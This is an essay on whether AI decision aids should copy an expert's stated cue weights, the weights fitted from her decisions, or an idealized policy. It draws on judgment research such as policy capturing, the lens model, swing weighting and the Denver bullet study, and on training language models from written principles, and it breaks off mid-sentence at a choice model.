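# Should AI decision aids copy an expert's stated values or their revealed judgment policy?

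## Three things an AI decision aid could copy

An AI decision aid is a program that scores or ranks cases for someone who has to decide about them, such as a doctor choosing who gets a drug, a loan officer or an admissions panel. Developers often want such an aid to decide as a good expert in the field would, but this aim is ambiguous. An expert's explanation of what matters in a case may not match the expert's own decisions, and after more thought, or with better information, the expert might reject both. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from psychologists, who have compared experts' explanations with their decisions since the 1950s, using regression equations where a developer would now use machine learning.

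A hypothetical doctor rates patients for a cholesterol-lowering drug using three cues, or pieces of information she can use to judge a case: cholesterol level, blood pressure and family history of heart disease. Each cue runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the most worrying. When a developer asks what matters to her, she says that cholesterol counts for 50 percent, blood pressure for 30 percent and family history for 20 percent. These are cue weights, which measure how much a change in each cue moves the judgment while the other cues stay fixed. A statistician then finds that weights of 70, 25 and 5 percent best reproduce a few hundred of her past ratings.

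An aid built on either set of weights multiplies each cue by its weight and adds up the results. For two of her patients the scores are:

| | Cholesterol | Blood pressure | Family history | Score on stated weights | Score on fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Patient B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The two aids rank A and B in opposite order. Over a whole practice, their scores would be similar, with a correlation of about 0.95 if the three cues vary independently and by the same amount. But the disagreements fall on patients with middling cholesterol and a bad family history, and the choice of weights can determine whether those patients get the drug. With a cut-off at 0.62, B would get the drug and A would not under the stated weights, while the fitted weights would reverse the two decisions.

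The weights she reports are her stated policy. The weights that regression recovers from her decisions are her fitted policy, which is as close to a "revealed" policy as anyone can compute. An aid could also copy her idealized policy, the rule she would follow under specified better conditions, such as having the latest trial results and time to think. Shown both sets of weights, she might be dismayed at how little family history had counted and decide to follow her stated weights. She might equally decide that her practice had been wiser than her account of it. If she settled on 60, 25 and 15, A and B would tie at 0.63. To find her idealized policy, someone has to choose the better conditions, then either put her in them or guess what she would do there. It can't be read from her past ratings or from a questionnaire she fills in between appointments.

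### Recovering a rule from decisions

Psychologists call the statistician's procedure policy capturing. *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) uses Dhami and Ayton's study of British judges' bail decisions as its worked example.

The researchers first choose the cues. Dhami and Ayton read the legal guidelines and the literature on bail, interviewed judges, and sat in on hearings. They then chose nine cues, including the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's ties to the community. This choice matters a great deal because a cue missing from the list can't receive a weight, however much the judges care about it.

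Researchers then need many cases. Each of 81 judges received 41 hypothetical defendants by post and chose between unconditional bail, bail with conditions and custody. Seven were duplicates, included to test whether a judge would decide the same case the same way twice. The researchers left another seven out of the analysis so that they could test the finished rule on decisions not used to produce it.

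People may judge a case on paper differently from a real one. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) reports a direct check in which rheumatologists judged how severe the disease was in patients at their clinics, then some weeks later judged the same observations written up as "paper patients". In a typical result, the two sets of judgments correlated at 0.9. Agreement was lower for ear infections. A model's predictions of test ordering by 98 family practitioners correlated at 0.74 with what the doctors did in practice.

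Next, the researchers regress each judge's decisions on the cues, one judge at a time. For the doctor the equation is:

rating = w₁ × cholesterol + w₂ × blood pressure + w₃ × family history + error

Regression finds the weights that minimize the total squared error over all her cases. The error term contains whatever a weighted sum of these three cues misses, which can be a lapse of attention, an unlisted cue, or a rule that is not a sum.

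The last step is to read off the weights, which takes some judgment because real cues are correlated with one another. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, gives an example in which one cue correlates at 0.40 with the judgments, and a second has no correlation with the judgments but correlates at 0.707 with the first. Regression gives the second cue a weight of −0.566, and would do so even if the judge had never seen that cue. Hoffman therefore multiplies each weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgments and divides by the squared multiple correlation, so that the shares sum to one. In his example, this assigns all of the credit to the first cue. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* favors the raw regression weight, the expected change in the rating for a one-unit change in the cue, because it stays the same when the correlations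 among the cues change. The doctor's 70, 25 and 5 are raw weights rescaled to add up to 100, and they are comparable only because all three of her cues run from 0 to 1.

Small weights need particular care. Researchers often count a cue as "used" if its weight is statistically significant, but *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment* points out that significance depends on the number of cues and cases in the study and on how well the whole equation fits. The doctor's 5 percent weight for family history might be significant with 500 patients but not with 50, even if she judged them all the same way.

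Stated weights are easier to collect. Hoffman asked his judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, and most were comfortable doing so, even those who thought no weighted sum could capture their reasoning. Experts have a mixed record on self-insight, which is how well their stated weights match the fitted ones.

### The lens model

Policy capturing describes how a judge makes judgments, not how good they are. To assess that, researchers need a second equation, fitted to the world instead of the person, and a way to compare the two. The usual framework is the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the study of visual perception from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. The model, as described in *Brunswik’s Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025), has something the judge cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather, on one side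 and the judgment on the other. The cues lie between them like a lens, and each is an imperfect sign of the hidden thing. Once somebody has measured the hidden thing, it serves as the criterion, the outcome against which researchers score the judgments.

In 1955, Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception to clinical judgment. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to a Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between these estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. Dhami and Mumpower report that the best weighted sum of the four most valid Rorschach cues correlated with IQ at only 0.479. The typical clinician was therefore about as accurate as any weighted sum of those cues could have been.

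The lens model equation, which Hammond and his colleagues introduced in 1964 and Ledyard Tucker simplified the same year, turns this kind of comparison into arithmetic:

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1−Rₑ²) √(1−Rₛ²)

- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the judge's judgments and the criterion.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the task: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the criterion.
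- Rₛ is consistency: how closely the judgments follow the judge's own linear fitted policy.
- G is the match between the two equations, that is, the correlation between what the judge's fitted policy predicts and what the best equation for the criterion predicts.
- C is the correlation between the leftovers, the parts of the judgments and of the criterion that neither weighted sum accounts for. It rises above zero if the judge picks up something real that the equations miss, such as an unlisted cue or a pattern among the listed ones.

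The equation follows from splitting each judgment and each outcome into a part that the cues predict and a residual. Regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the same cues. The cross terms therefore vanish from the correlation between judgments and outcomes, leaving one term for the two predicted parts and one for the two residuals. In standardized units, the predicted part of the judgments has a standard deviation of Rₛ and the residual has a standard deviation of √(1−Rₛ²). The same holds for outcomes with Rₑ in place of Rₛ, which gives the equation. The residual term is small in most studies, and *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) leaves it out.

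A consistent judge can still have a low Rₛ. A doctor who applied a complicated rule flawlessly would give the same answer to the same patient every time, but no weighted sum would closely fit those answers. G can also be high when the judge's weights differ from the best ones, because quite different weights produce nearly the same scores when the cues are strongly correlated.

To illustrate the equation, suppose the doctor's ratings are forecasts of heart attacks, with Rₑ = 0.6, G = 0.9, Rₛ = 0.8 and C = 0. Her achievement is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.43. Her own fitted policy, applied with perfect consistency, would reach 0.54, which is why a model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert. An outcome-fitted model, whose weights come from the heart attacks rather than any doctor's judgments, would reach 0.6.

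### Prediction tasks and value tasks

All of this arithmetic needs a criterion. Forecasting heart attacks is a prediction task, because we can wait ten years and count them. Deciding who should get the drug is at least partly a value task, because it also depends on how bad the side effects are compared with the heart attacks the drug prevents, how much a year of life at 80 counts compared with one at 50, and what else the money could be spent on. No later event shows that a doctor got those comparisons right. A doctor can rate the same woman on the same three cues for either task, and a column of ratings in a database may not show which task it was. Loans and admissions also involve both kinds of task. Default and college grades are criteria, but repayment records can't settle whether a bank ought to take chances on first-time borrowers.

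Policy capturing got its name from researchers who had no criterion to predict. In the 1950s, a personnel laboratory at Lackland Air Force Base wanted to assign recruits to jobs so as to maximize the total payoff to the Air Force. The researchers had the mathematics but not the payoffs. Joe Ward, one of the researchers, recalls in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022) that everyone he asked said nobody knew what a given person was worth in a given job. Ward's group replied that the Air Force could then dismiss its job counselors and assign people at random. Since the counselors were presumably maximizing something, the group fitted regressions to their decisions and used the predictions as the missing payoffs. This made the counselors' habits the definition of value. If they undervalued some kind of recruit, the predicted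 payoffs would be too low as well, and nothing in the procedure could have revealed the error.

Ward later worked on an alternative he called policy specifying, in which the judge builds a formula, looks at the scores it gives, and adjusts the formula until the scores seem right. The Air Force used this method in a recruiting system. It produces a stated policy that the judge has revised after seeing its consequences, which is a modest step toward an idealized policy.

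A criterion can also be missing for more ordinary reasons. Dhami and Mumpower cite four from Ray Cooksey, who wrote a standard text on these methods: there may be no definitive correct answer, the law or research ethics may make the outcome impossible to obtain, the outcome may arrive after the study ends, or the cases may be hypothetical and so have no outcomes. Only the first makes the task a value task. Dhami and Ayton could not score their bail judges because the defendants were invented, but whether a real defendant appears for trial is a matter of fact. Some researchers use other experts' opinions as the criterion instead. The calculation still works, but it measures agreement between people, who may all be mistaken.

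The missing criterion limits what the research record can show. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a meta-analysis of lens model studies, began with about 200 works, excluded those without criterion data and some other kinds, and kept 78 that reported the necessary statistics. Its averages for the accuracy of people and of fitted policies therefore all come from tasks with a known outcome. Yet Hammond observed that the most widely used version of the lens model has no criterion side. A researcher using that version can compute Rₛ and the cue weights, but not rₐ or G, which require a criterion. A high Rₛ shows only that judgments are consistent, so a loan officer who marks down every applicant from one neighborhood can have one.

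Researchers disagree about how much can be said without a criterion. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat unwanted variation between judges as a fault that an organization can measure without knowing the true answer. They also concede, in a passage quoted by Hai-Jew (2023) in *Book review*, that their equation for error does not apply to evaluative judgments, because error presupposes a true value. Doherty and colleagues object that what *Noise* calls "stable pattern noise", one judge's steady departure from the others, is that judge's policy and reflects goals, values, training and experience. They think such differences often mark honest disagreement and deserve examination. Their objection seems right for value tasks. If two doctors weigh side effects differently, averaging their judgments produces a third opinion, with no statistical reason to think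 it is better than either of theirs.

If there is a measured outcome, developers can test the stated, fitted and idealized policies against it. They should also test a model fitted directly to the outcome, which may make copying the expert pointless. Without such an outcome, a high correlation between an aid and an expert shows that the aid copies the expert faithfully, but not whether it copies the right thing.

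### What a good fit leaves open

The doctor's 70, 25 and 5 describe her decisions, but they don't establish that she said one thing and "really" valued another. Hoffman warned against reading a model as a discovery about the judge's mind in the same paper in which he proposed his remedy for tangled cues. Suppose the formula X + Y predicts a judge's decisions almost perfectly. Then √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts them equally well, because the two are equal for positive numbers. The first formula involves only addition and the second involves squares, products and a root, but no decision could show which one the judge uses. Hoffman borrowed a term for this problem from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so chemical analysis can't distinguish them, but their crystal structures differ. When one forms by alteration of the other, mineralogists call it a paramorph. Hoffman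 called a regression model of a judge "paramorphic" because it can describe the judge's decisions accurately without showing how the judge reaches them.

Researchers in the field did not always heed this. In 1964 Hammond and his co-authors wrote that clinicians' reasoning was nearly identical to multiple regression "both in function and in content". By 1996 Hammond listed his overemphasis on regression among his sins. Since 1964, other researchers have fitted judges' decisions with rules that involve no weighing, some of which stop after a single cue, as Dhami and Ayton did for bail decisions. Thomas Stewart, another researcher in this tradition, recalls his distaste for the term "policy capturing".

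An aid that only has to reproduce decisions can ignore this caution when choosing between Hoffman's two formulas, but most rival descriptions agree on ordinary cases and differ on rare ones. Suppose the doctor actually checks cholesterol first, prescribes whenever it is high, and considers the other cues only when it is borderline. Her usual patients' risk factors tend to rise together, so a weighted sum with weights of 70, 25 and 5 could imitate her rule very well for them. But if a patient has cholesterol at 0.8 and no other risk factors, the fitted policy scores him at 0.56, below the cut-off of 0.62, and the aid advises against a drug that she would have prescribed on cholesterol alone.

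## The case for copying what experts say they value

An aid that uses the doctor's stated weights follows a rule anyone can read: 50 percent for cholesterol, 30 percent for blood pressure and 20 percent for family history. People who favor copying stated weights are mostly thinking of value tasks.

1. If no outcome can expose a bad policy, people have to find its faults by examining the policy itself.
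2. To do that they need the policy in writing, and someone who will either defend it or change it.
3. An expert's stated policy gives them both. A file of her past decisions gives them neither.
4. The aid will meet cases unlike any in that file, and a stated principle can still cover them.
5. When an expert's principles and decisions conflict, the decisions are more likely to be the mistake.
6. So the aid should follow the stated policy.

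Fitted weights can also be written down, but nobody has put them forward as right. If a patient asks why his father's heart attack counted for so little, the doctor can defend the 20 percent weight she stated for family history or give it up. The 5 percent weight fitted to her past ratings only describes how she made them. A stated policy is also easier to correct. An ethics committee that thinks family history deserves 30 percent can change the number and list the patients whose treatment would change. If the committee changes a fitted weight by hand, the result is the committee's stated policy and no longer the doctor's fitted one.

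The psychologist Robyn Dawes saw a committee come to accept this view. In 1970 he suggested that the fellowship committee at the University of Oregon use a point system, with explicit measures of merit and need, to divide cuts in federal fellowships among departments. Dawes (1979) recalls in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that the answer was "you can't systemize human judgment." Six months later the committee adopted such a system, after realizing that it could not, politically or ethically, cut fellowships by intuition.

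Rules derived from old decisions have trouble with new cases. Regression on a doctor's past decisions can't assign a weight to a blood test that goes on sale next year, but the doctor can, perhaps by reasoning from a principle such as treating first the people who stand to lose the most healthy years.

The claim that experts' decisions are more likely to be wrong than their stated values is the easiest to dispute. In its favor, *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) cites studies in which people judging complicated things as a whole simplified without noticing, and typically used fewer cues than they said they did. Dawes concluded from similar evidence in 1977 that values built from separate judgments of the parts deserve more trust than overall judgments. Economists have usually held instead that people can value a whole but can't divide that value among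 its parts. And a doctor who says family history matters but neglects it in her decisions may have learned something from her patients that she can't put into words. Measuring how often experts' stated weights match their decisions wouldn't settle which is wrong when they differ.

### What a weight means

The argument also assumes that a stated weight has a definite meaning. Often it has none until someone adds more information. Decision analysts, who help people with hard choices by breaking them into parts, worked this out in detail, and the standard treatment is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. For a choice that turns on survival and cost, the simplest version of their model is:

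value = k₁ × survival score + k₂ × cost score

Each score runs from 0 for the worst level among the options to 1 for the best, and the weights k₁ and k₂ sum to one. A weight is therefore the value of going from worst to best on one attribute while the other stays fixed. With three or more attributes, adding the scores also requires that the trade-off between any two attributes not depend on the levels of the others.

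Suppose a hospital panel is choosing among treatments with five-year survival rates between 60 and 80 percent and costs between $10,000 and $20,000 per patient. In swing weighting, the analyst asks the panel to imagine a treatment with the worst value of each, 60 percent survival at $20,000, and to choose one attribute to raise to its best level. The panel chooses survival, so the analyst gives the swing from 60 to 80 percent 100 points. The panel then judges the swing in cost, from $20,000 to $10,000, to be worth 25 points. Dividing each score by the total of 125 gives weights of 0.8 for survival and 0.2 for cost.

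If value rises evenly along both scales, these answers also imply that 20 percentage points of survival are worth four times $10,000, or $2,000 per point. An analyst can get the same weights with a trade-off question, by asking how much extra survival would exactly make up for a rise in cost from $10,000 to $20,000. A panel with these values would say five points.

A month later the panel has to choose between one treatment with 80 percent survival at $50,000 and another with 78 percent at $10,000. At $2,000 a point, the extra survival is worth $4,000 and the saving is $40,000, so the weights have to change:

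| | Survival range | Cost range | Weight on survival | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 60 to 80 percent | $10,000 to $20,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Second choice | 78 to 80 percent | $10,000 to $50,000 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The panel's values never changed, but "survival matters more than cost" was true only for the first of its two choices. If the panel had kept its old weights for the second, it would have picked the expensive treatment and implicitly valued a point of survival at $80,000, forty times as much as before. Likewise, the doctor can't know what her "50 percent for cholesterol" means until she knows which cholesterol levels 0 and 1 stand for.

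The psychologist Ward Edwards wanted a method that busy people would put up with. In his original technique, SMART, people stated directly how important each attribute was. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, offered two replacements. In SMARTS, people weight swings instead. In SMARTER, they only rank the swings, and the method takes the average of all the weights that fit the ranking. For two attributes, this always gives 0.75 and 0.25. Those weights are close to the panel's in the first choice but rather far from them in the second.

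People adjust their weights too little for ranges, even when analysts spell the ranges out. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* describes two experiments in which direct ratings of importance did not change with the range at all. In *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements* (1993), people adjusted under both methods tested, but by less than the theory requires. A partial adjustment can still leave a large error. If the panel had moved only as far as equal weights for its second choice, it would have been valuing a point of survival at $20,000, ten times its earlier price. Parnell and Trainor (2009) found that many analysts unfamiliar with the mathematics also set weights by importance alone.

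The doctor's developer asked her what matters without mentioning ranges, so some of the gap between her stated and fitted weights could come from the question. A developer who wants to copy stated values should at least ask how much a swing across each range matters before concluding that she doesn't act on the values she states.

### Whether there is a value to report

In "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?" (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised the more basic question of whether people already hold the values they are asked about. The possibilities lie between two extremes. At one, people have a definite value for whatever a researcher asks about, and the researcher can bring it out with a good question. At the other, they have a few basic values and must work out the answer on the spot. Fischhoff (2005) based an account of elicitation on the idea that people derive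 specific values from more general ones.

Gregory and colleagues collected evidence for the second view while criticizing surveys that ask people what they would pay for things like a cleaner lake. In a 1979 experiment, people compared the harm to society of a death from each of 34 causes with a standard loss. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for the other. The first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times the standard and the second at 0.89 times, which works out to $910,000 and $8,900. The two groups' average answers for the 34 causes had a correlation of 0.94. People had stable views about which deaths were worse, but apparently had no dollar figure in mind for any of them.

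Other answers reversed depending on how the question was asked. People favored a better camera or video recorder over an improvement in air quality when they said how much they would pay for each, but they favored the cleaner air when they chose between the two, and it isn't obvious which answer shows their real preference.

Gregory and colleagues reply that elicitation should help people construct a value, so the person designing the questions should work as an architect rather than an archaeologist. The designer first finds out which aspects people care about, then takes them through the trade-offs, and leaves out considerations that have no legitimate place in the decision. Gregory and colleagues suspect, for instance, that people would pay very different sums to restore a habitat depending on whether a storm or a hated chemical company had damaged it, even where the law makes blame irrelevant.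 A doctor might likewise feel less sympathy for patients who smoke. If she has to write down her reasons, she or her hospital can decide whether blame should be one of them.

This seems a good defense of elicitation, but it implies that the aid may not be copying values the doctor already had. If she works out her weights during the interview, the aid copies weights that she and the analyst made together, and another analyst might have helped her reach different ones. The reason to use her stated policy is then that she has thought about it and will stand by it. One session with one questionnaire is weak evidence of that. It would be better to ask her in two ways, show her where her answers differ and let her resolve the differences.

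Some decision analysts doubt that people can discover their values by reflection alone. *Rethinking value elicitation for personal consequential decisions* (1999) supports the organization theorist James March's view that people discover their values best by choosing and experimenting. On this account, formal analysis can be unhelpful when people can't picture what living with an option would be like. A newly qualified doctor asked to weigh muscle pain against heart attacks may be in that position. In *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking* (2002), the computer scientists Carenini and Poole discussed what constructed preferences mean for AI programs that ask people what they want.

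### The Denver bullet study

The best-known attempt to use stated values in a public decision concerned police ammunition. In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed bullets, which it thought too weak to stop a person from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, arguing that it flattens on impact and so penetrates less, stops people better and ricochets less. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that these were really outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and caused far worse injuries. A proposed city law, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them. There were public hearings, and each side found ballistics experts to support it.

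Kenneth Hammond, who had brought the lens model to clinical judgment, and Leonard Adelman took up the dispute. They thought both sides, by arguing about particular bullets, were confusing what a police bullet ought to do with what each bullet does. Officials were making ballistics judgments and ballistics experts were making policy judgments, both as amateurs. Hammond and Adelman separated the jobs. The policymakers gave them three dimensions that mattered: stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these dimensions, without saying which bullet the city should buy.

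The ratings settled part of the dispute. Injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, because both depend on how deeply a bullet penetrates. Stopping effectiveness depends more on the width of the entry wound, so a bullet could be better at stopping people without being more harmful.

The policymakers still could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones. When they combined the equal weights with the experts' ratings, they found a bullet that beat the standard one on all three dimensions and was less likely to cause injury than the chief's choice. They reported in 1976 that the city council and everyone else concerned had accepted the bullet and that the police were using it.

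The study is good evidence for separating facts from values, but weaker evidence for eliciting weights, since no agreed weights ever existed. Dawes adds in a footnote that for all but eight of the bullets, some other bullet was at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and harm, and better on at least one. Any sensible weights would therefore have led to one of those eight. Giving each of the three dimensions a third of the weight made harm count about twice as much as stopping effectiveness, because two of the dimensions were nearly the same measure of harm. If the policymakers had listed harm as a single dimension, equal weighting would have made it count the same as stopping effectiveness.

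The facts were later disputed. In November 1975 Jordan Paust, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote to the ACLU of Colorado about a "new proposed Denver bullet", which may or may not be the one that Hammond and Adelman found. In *Letter from Paust to Town RE*, Paust (1975) wrote that it would transfer 290 foot-pounds of energy to a body, about 3.6 times the figure for a normal .38 Special, and argued that more energy means a worse wound. Measuring injury by energy instead of the experts' ratings could change which bullet ranks best.

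### Whose values count

Adelman later concluded from Denver and similar projects that policymakers should be responsible for judgments of value and technical experts for judgments of fact, as Dhami and Mumpower summarize. A formula can then combine the two. Under this rule, the ballistics experts' own values did not belong in the formula.

The rule makes it harder to justify copying the doctor. The 50 percent she gives cholesterol combines a forecast of heart attacks, which is her field, with a view of how much preventing one is worth. Her training gives her little special authority on the second question, because the patient will have the heart attack or the side effects, and the public or an insurer may pay for the drug.

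Gun policy shows how easily values and factual beliefs get confused. RAND's *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* sorted experts into a permissive and a restrictive group by their views on 15 policies. The groups appeared to agree on what gun policy should achieve but disagree on which policies would achieve it. An aid that copied one group's recommendations would mostly be copying its factual beliefs, even though it would seem to be taking a side on values.

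In some cases an expert's own values deserve weight. A university may let its admissions panel decide what kind of class to admit, and the panel's stated priorities are then the right ones to copy, at least until the university overrules them. A bank can give its loan officers similar authority, within the law. Long experience can also teach a doctor what life with a side effect is like, which patients who have never had it may misjudge. She can use that knowledge to inform patients as they form their own values, though it doesn't obviously entitle her to decide for them. When a patient is unconscious and has no family, someone else has to supply the values, and the doctor may be the best person available.

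Analysts have also asked the public directly, which is harder than asking one expert. Keeney and two colleagues held two forums on long-term energy policy with selected members of the West German public, and combined the participants' values with experts' assessments of the facts. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* reports that the participants were comfortable with the procedure. The values they gave in the formal exercise often conflicted with those they gave informally, and they were eager to resolve the differences. This is roughly what people who hold the architects' view of elicitation hope for, though those who agree to attend a forum on energy policy may be more patient than most.

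### Training from written principles

Developers of large language models now use a version of the stated-values approach in which a document sets out the policy. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced Constitutional AI, which relies on a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain English. In the first stage, the model answered harmful requests, criticized each answer against one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers used those choices to train a second model to score answers, and used the scores for further training by reinforcement learning. People still judged which answers were helpful, but the written principles replaced human ratings of harm.

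The documents have since grown longer. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 consists mostly of reasons for the conduct it prescribes, plus a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that ranks the company's rules above the instructions of a business building on the model, and those above the user's. This ranking makes explicit whose values count, and critics can quote it and argue with it. Neither document is an expert's policy for a particular job, but a hospital could use the same kind of training with principles its doctors had written.

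*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for not inferring people's principles from their choices alone. The first is that a choice can fit many principles. In one example, a user types a nonsense sentence, "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and two answers both ask politely what it means. An annotator prefers the longer one, explaining in writing that the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the choice might naturally infer a taste for detail.

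The other reason is that everyday choices seldom involve rare dangers. Bell and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for preferring particular answers with what other people, before talking to any model, said they wanted from AI in general. The reasons were largely about direct, correct answers. Fairness and safety came up much more often in the general statements. A model that already avoids vile answers gives annotators few chances to reject one, so a record of their choices would contain little sign that they care. Likewise, a doctor's records would contain little sign that she cares about a danger her clinic already prevents.

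In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project, members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. A later system from Bell and colleagues turns both people's reasons and their general statements into candidate principles, groups similar ones and has a language model summarize each group. For the general statements, the grouping method is designed to keep minority views from being lost among the majority's. In a survey, people preferred the constitution from this system to one inferred from choices alone. That preference is evidence about which principles people would endorse, but not about how well a model follows them.

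Written principles raise the problem of ranges again, because they seldom include any. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and observed that guidelines for AI too often describe values in non-specific language, which leaves developers to interpret them. "Put survival before cost" is a principle of this kind. A model trained on it has to put a price on a percentage point of survival, and no one at the hospital will have approved that price. The panel could instead write that it will pay about $2,000 per patient for each percentage point of five-year survival, and specify the range over which it meant that to hold, but it would be much harder to get a committee to approve such a statement.

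## The case for copying how experts actually decide

A hospital panel that is unwilling to approve a price for a percentage point of survival may still have been choosing treatments for years. Each time it paid for a better treatment, or rejected one because of the cost, it left some evidence of the price it was willing to pay. A statistician could estimate that price from the minutes of its meetings without asking anyone to state it. Researchers were inferring weights from decisions in this way before they had computers, and their first studies involved decisions about corn.

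### From corn judges to models that replace the judge

In the 1910s, American experts rated ears of corn in the spring to predict the size of the crop. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes how a researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears and fitted a model to a typical expert's ratings. The experts largely agreed with one another, and the model followed their ratings closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear. *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn* (Love and Wentz, 1917) reported that length was too weakly related to yield to be useful for judging seed corn.

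Henry Wallace drew on Hughes's work for a 1923 article about how corn judges think. Frederick Winslow Taylor had studied how to improve manual jobs such as handling pig iron, and Wallace concluded that mental work could be studied too. The fitted weights were useful here for criticizing the judges' decisions, but an aid that copied them would have kept overrating long ears.

Psychologists took up the method again in the 1950s. Hoffman had two judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues, then rate the same people again several days later. For one judge, the best weighted sum of the cues predicted the ratings better than the judge's own earlier ratings did, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.88.

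Factory managers came next. Suppose a firm sets next month's production using a weighted sum of forecast sales, current stock and workforce size. An analyst would normally derive the weights from the firm's costs. Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, instead derived them from the managers' own past decisions, and tried the idea on half a dozen test cases. His theory was that managers decide well on average but vary a lot around that average, so a rule based on their average behavior should improve on their monthly decisions. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, proposed three conditions that must hold for the theory to be valid, and used them to evaluate a production planning model at an electronics firm.

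By the mid-1960s several researchers wanted to replace human judges with models of them. In 1965 Joe Ward, who had fitted regressions to the decisions of Air Force job counselors, and his colleague Davis described a system in which a computer would learn to predict an institution's assignments and its predictions would become the decisions. A year later Dudycha and Naylor wrote that a person who has produced a strategy should be "removed from the system and replaced by his own strategy". Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, collected these proposals and added a test in which models of clinical psychologists usually diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologists did. Dawes named the practice bootstrapping because the judges seemed to be lifting themselves by their own bootstraps.

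The method also spread outside universities. On a flight in the early 1970s, Armstrong happened to sit next to Ed Snider, the owner of the Philadelphia Flyers hockey team. He hoped to sell Snider a model for choosing players, but the team was already using one.

### Why decisions might be the better evidence

Ward Edwards, whose SMART technique asks people for weights directly, compared the two traditions in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing* (1971). One breaks a judgment into parts and combines them with a formula, and the other models a skilled judge. He wrote that both worked, and that nobody had begun to ask which worked better, or when. The case for starting from experts' decisions therefore rested mostly on argument.

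The main premise is that much expertise is tacit. A doctor may have learned from thousands of patients how much a family history should worry her, without ever having put a number on it. If a developer asks for a number, she has to make it up, whereas her decisions already reflect what she learned. Doherty and colleagues report an unpublished comparison that supports part of this. Faculty at Bowling Green State University assigned salaries to profiles of their colleagues, and 40 of them also stated how much each item in the profile should count. For all 40, weights fitted to their salary assignments predicted their further assignments better than the stated weights did. Their decisions followed a pattern that they didn't describe accurately, although the result doesn't show whether it was a good pattern.

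An expert's tacit skill may also lie in something other than how they weight the evidence. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* describes a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors coded the features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the coded features did predict survival. The doctors could identify relevant features but combined them poorly, so an aid fitted to their overall ratings would have copied their poor weighting instead of their skill at choosing and coding the features.

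Experts' decisions are also evidence of what they value because those decisions have consequences. A doctor risks nothing by telling an interviewer that side effects matter a great deal, but when she withholds a drug because of them, she accepts a higher risk of a heart attack in a patient she will see again. Economists have used similar reasoning to infer shoppers' preferences from their purchases since Paul Samuelson proposed the approach in 1938. However, a doctor may also be responding to consequences that shouldn't influence her decision, such as lawsuits.

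A large set of past decisions is also less affected by an expert's bad days than a single interview is. Goldberg observed that a clinician "has his days" and listed boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction among the causes. If their effects are random, they tend to cancel out in the fitted weights. The remaining uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so 400 decisions leave half as much as 100.

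Averaging does not correct mistakes that are not random. In their 1965 discussion of Ward and Davis's proposal, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser pointed out that the computer would reproduce any misconception the judges shared. The corn judges did share one. Armstrong gives the example of academic reviewers, whom several experiments have found to be biased against surprising results. A model of such reviewers would apply the bias every time, and Armstrong advises researchers with new findings to hope that the review system stays unreliable.

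### Estimating weights from choices

Many experts choose between cases and never rate them. An admissions panel takes one applicant and turns another away, and a doctor with one free appointment decides which of two patients gets it. Let a stand for the first patient's cues, b for the second patient's and w for the weights. A standard model gives the probability that the doctor picks the first patient as:

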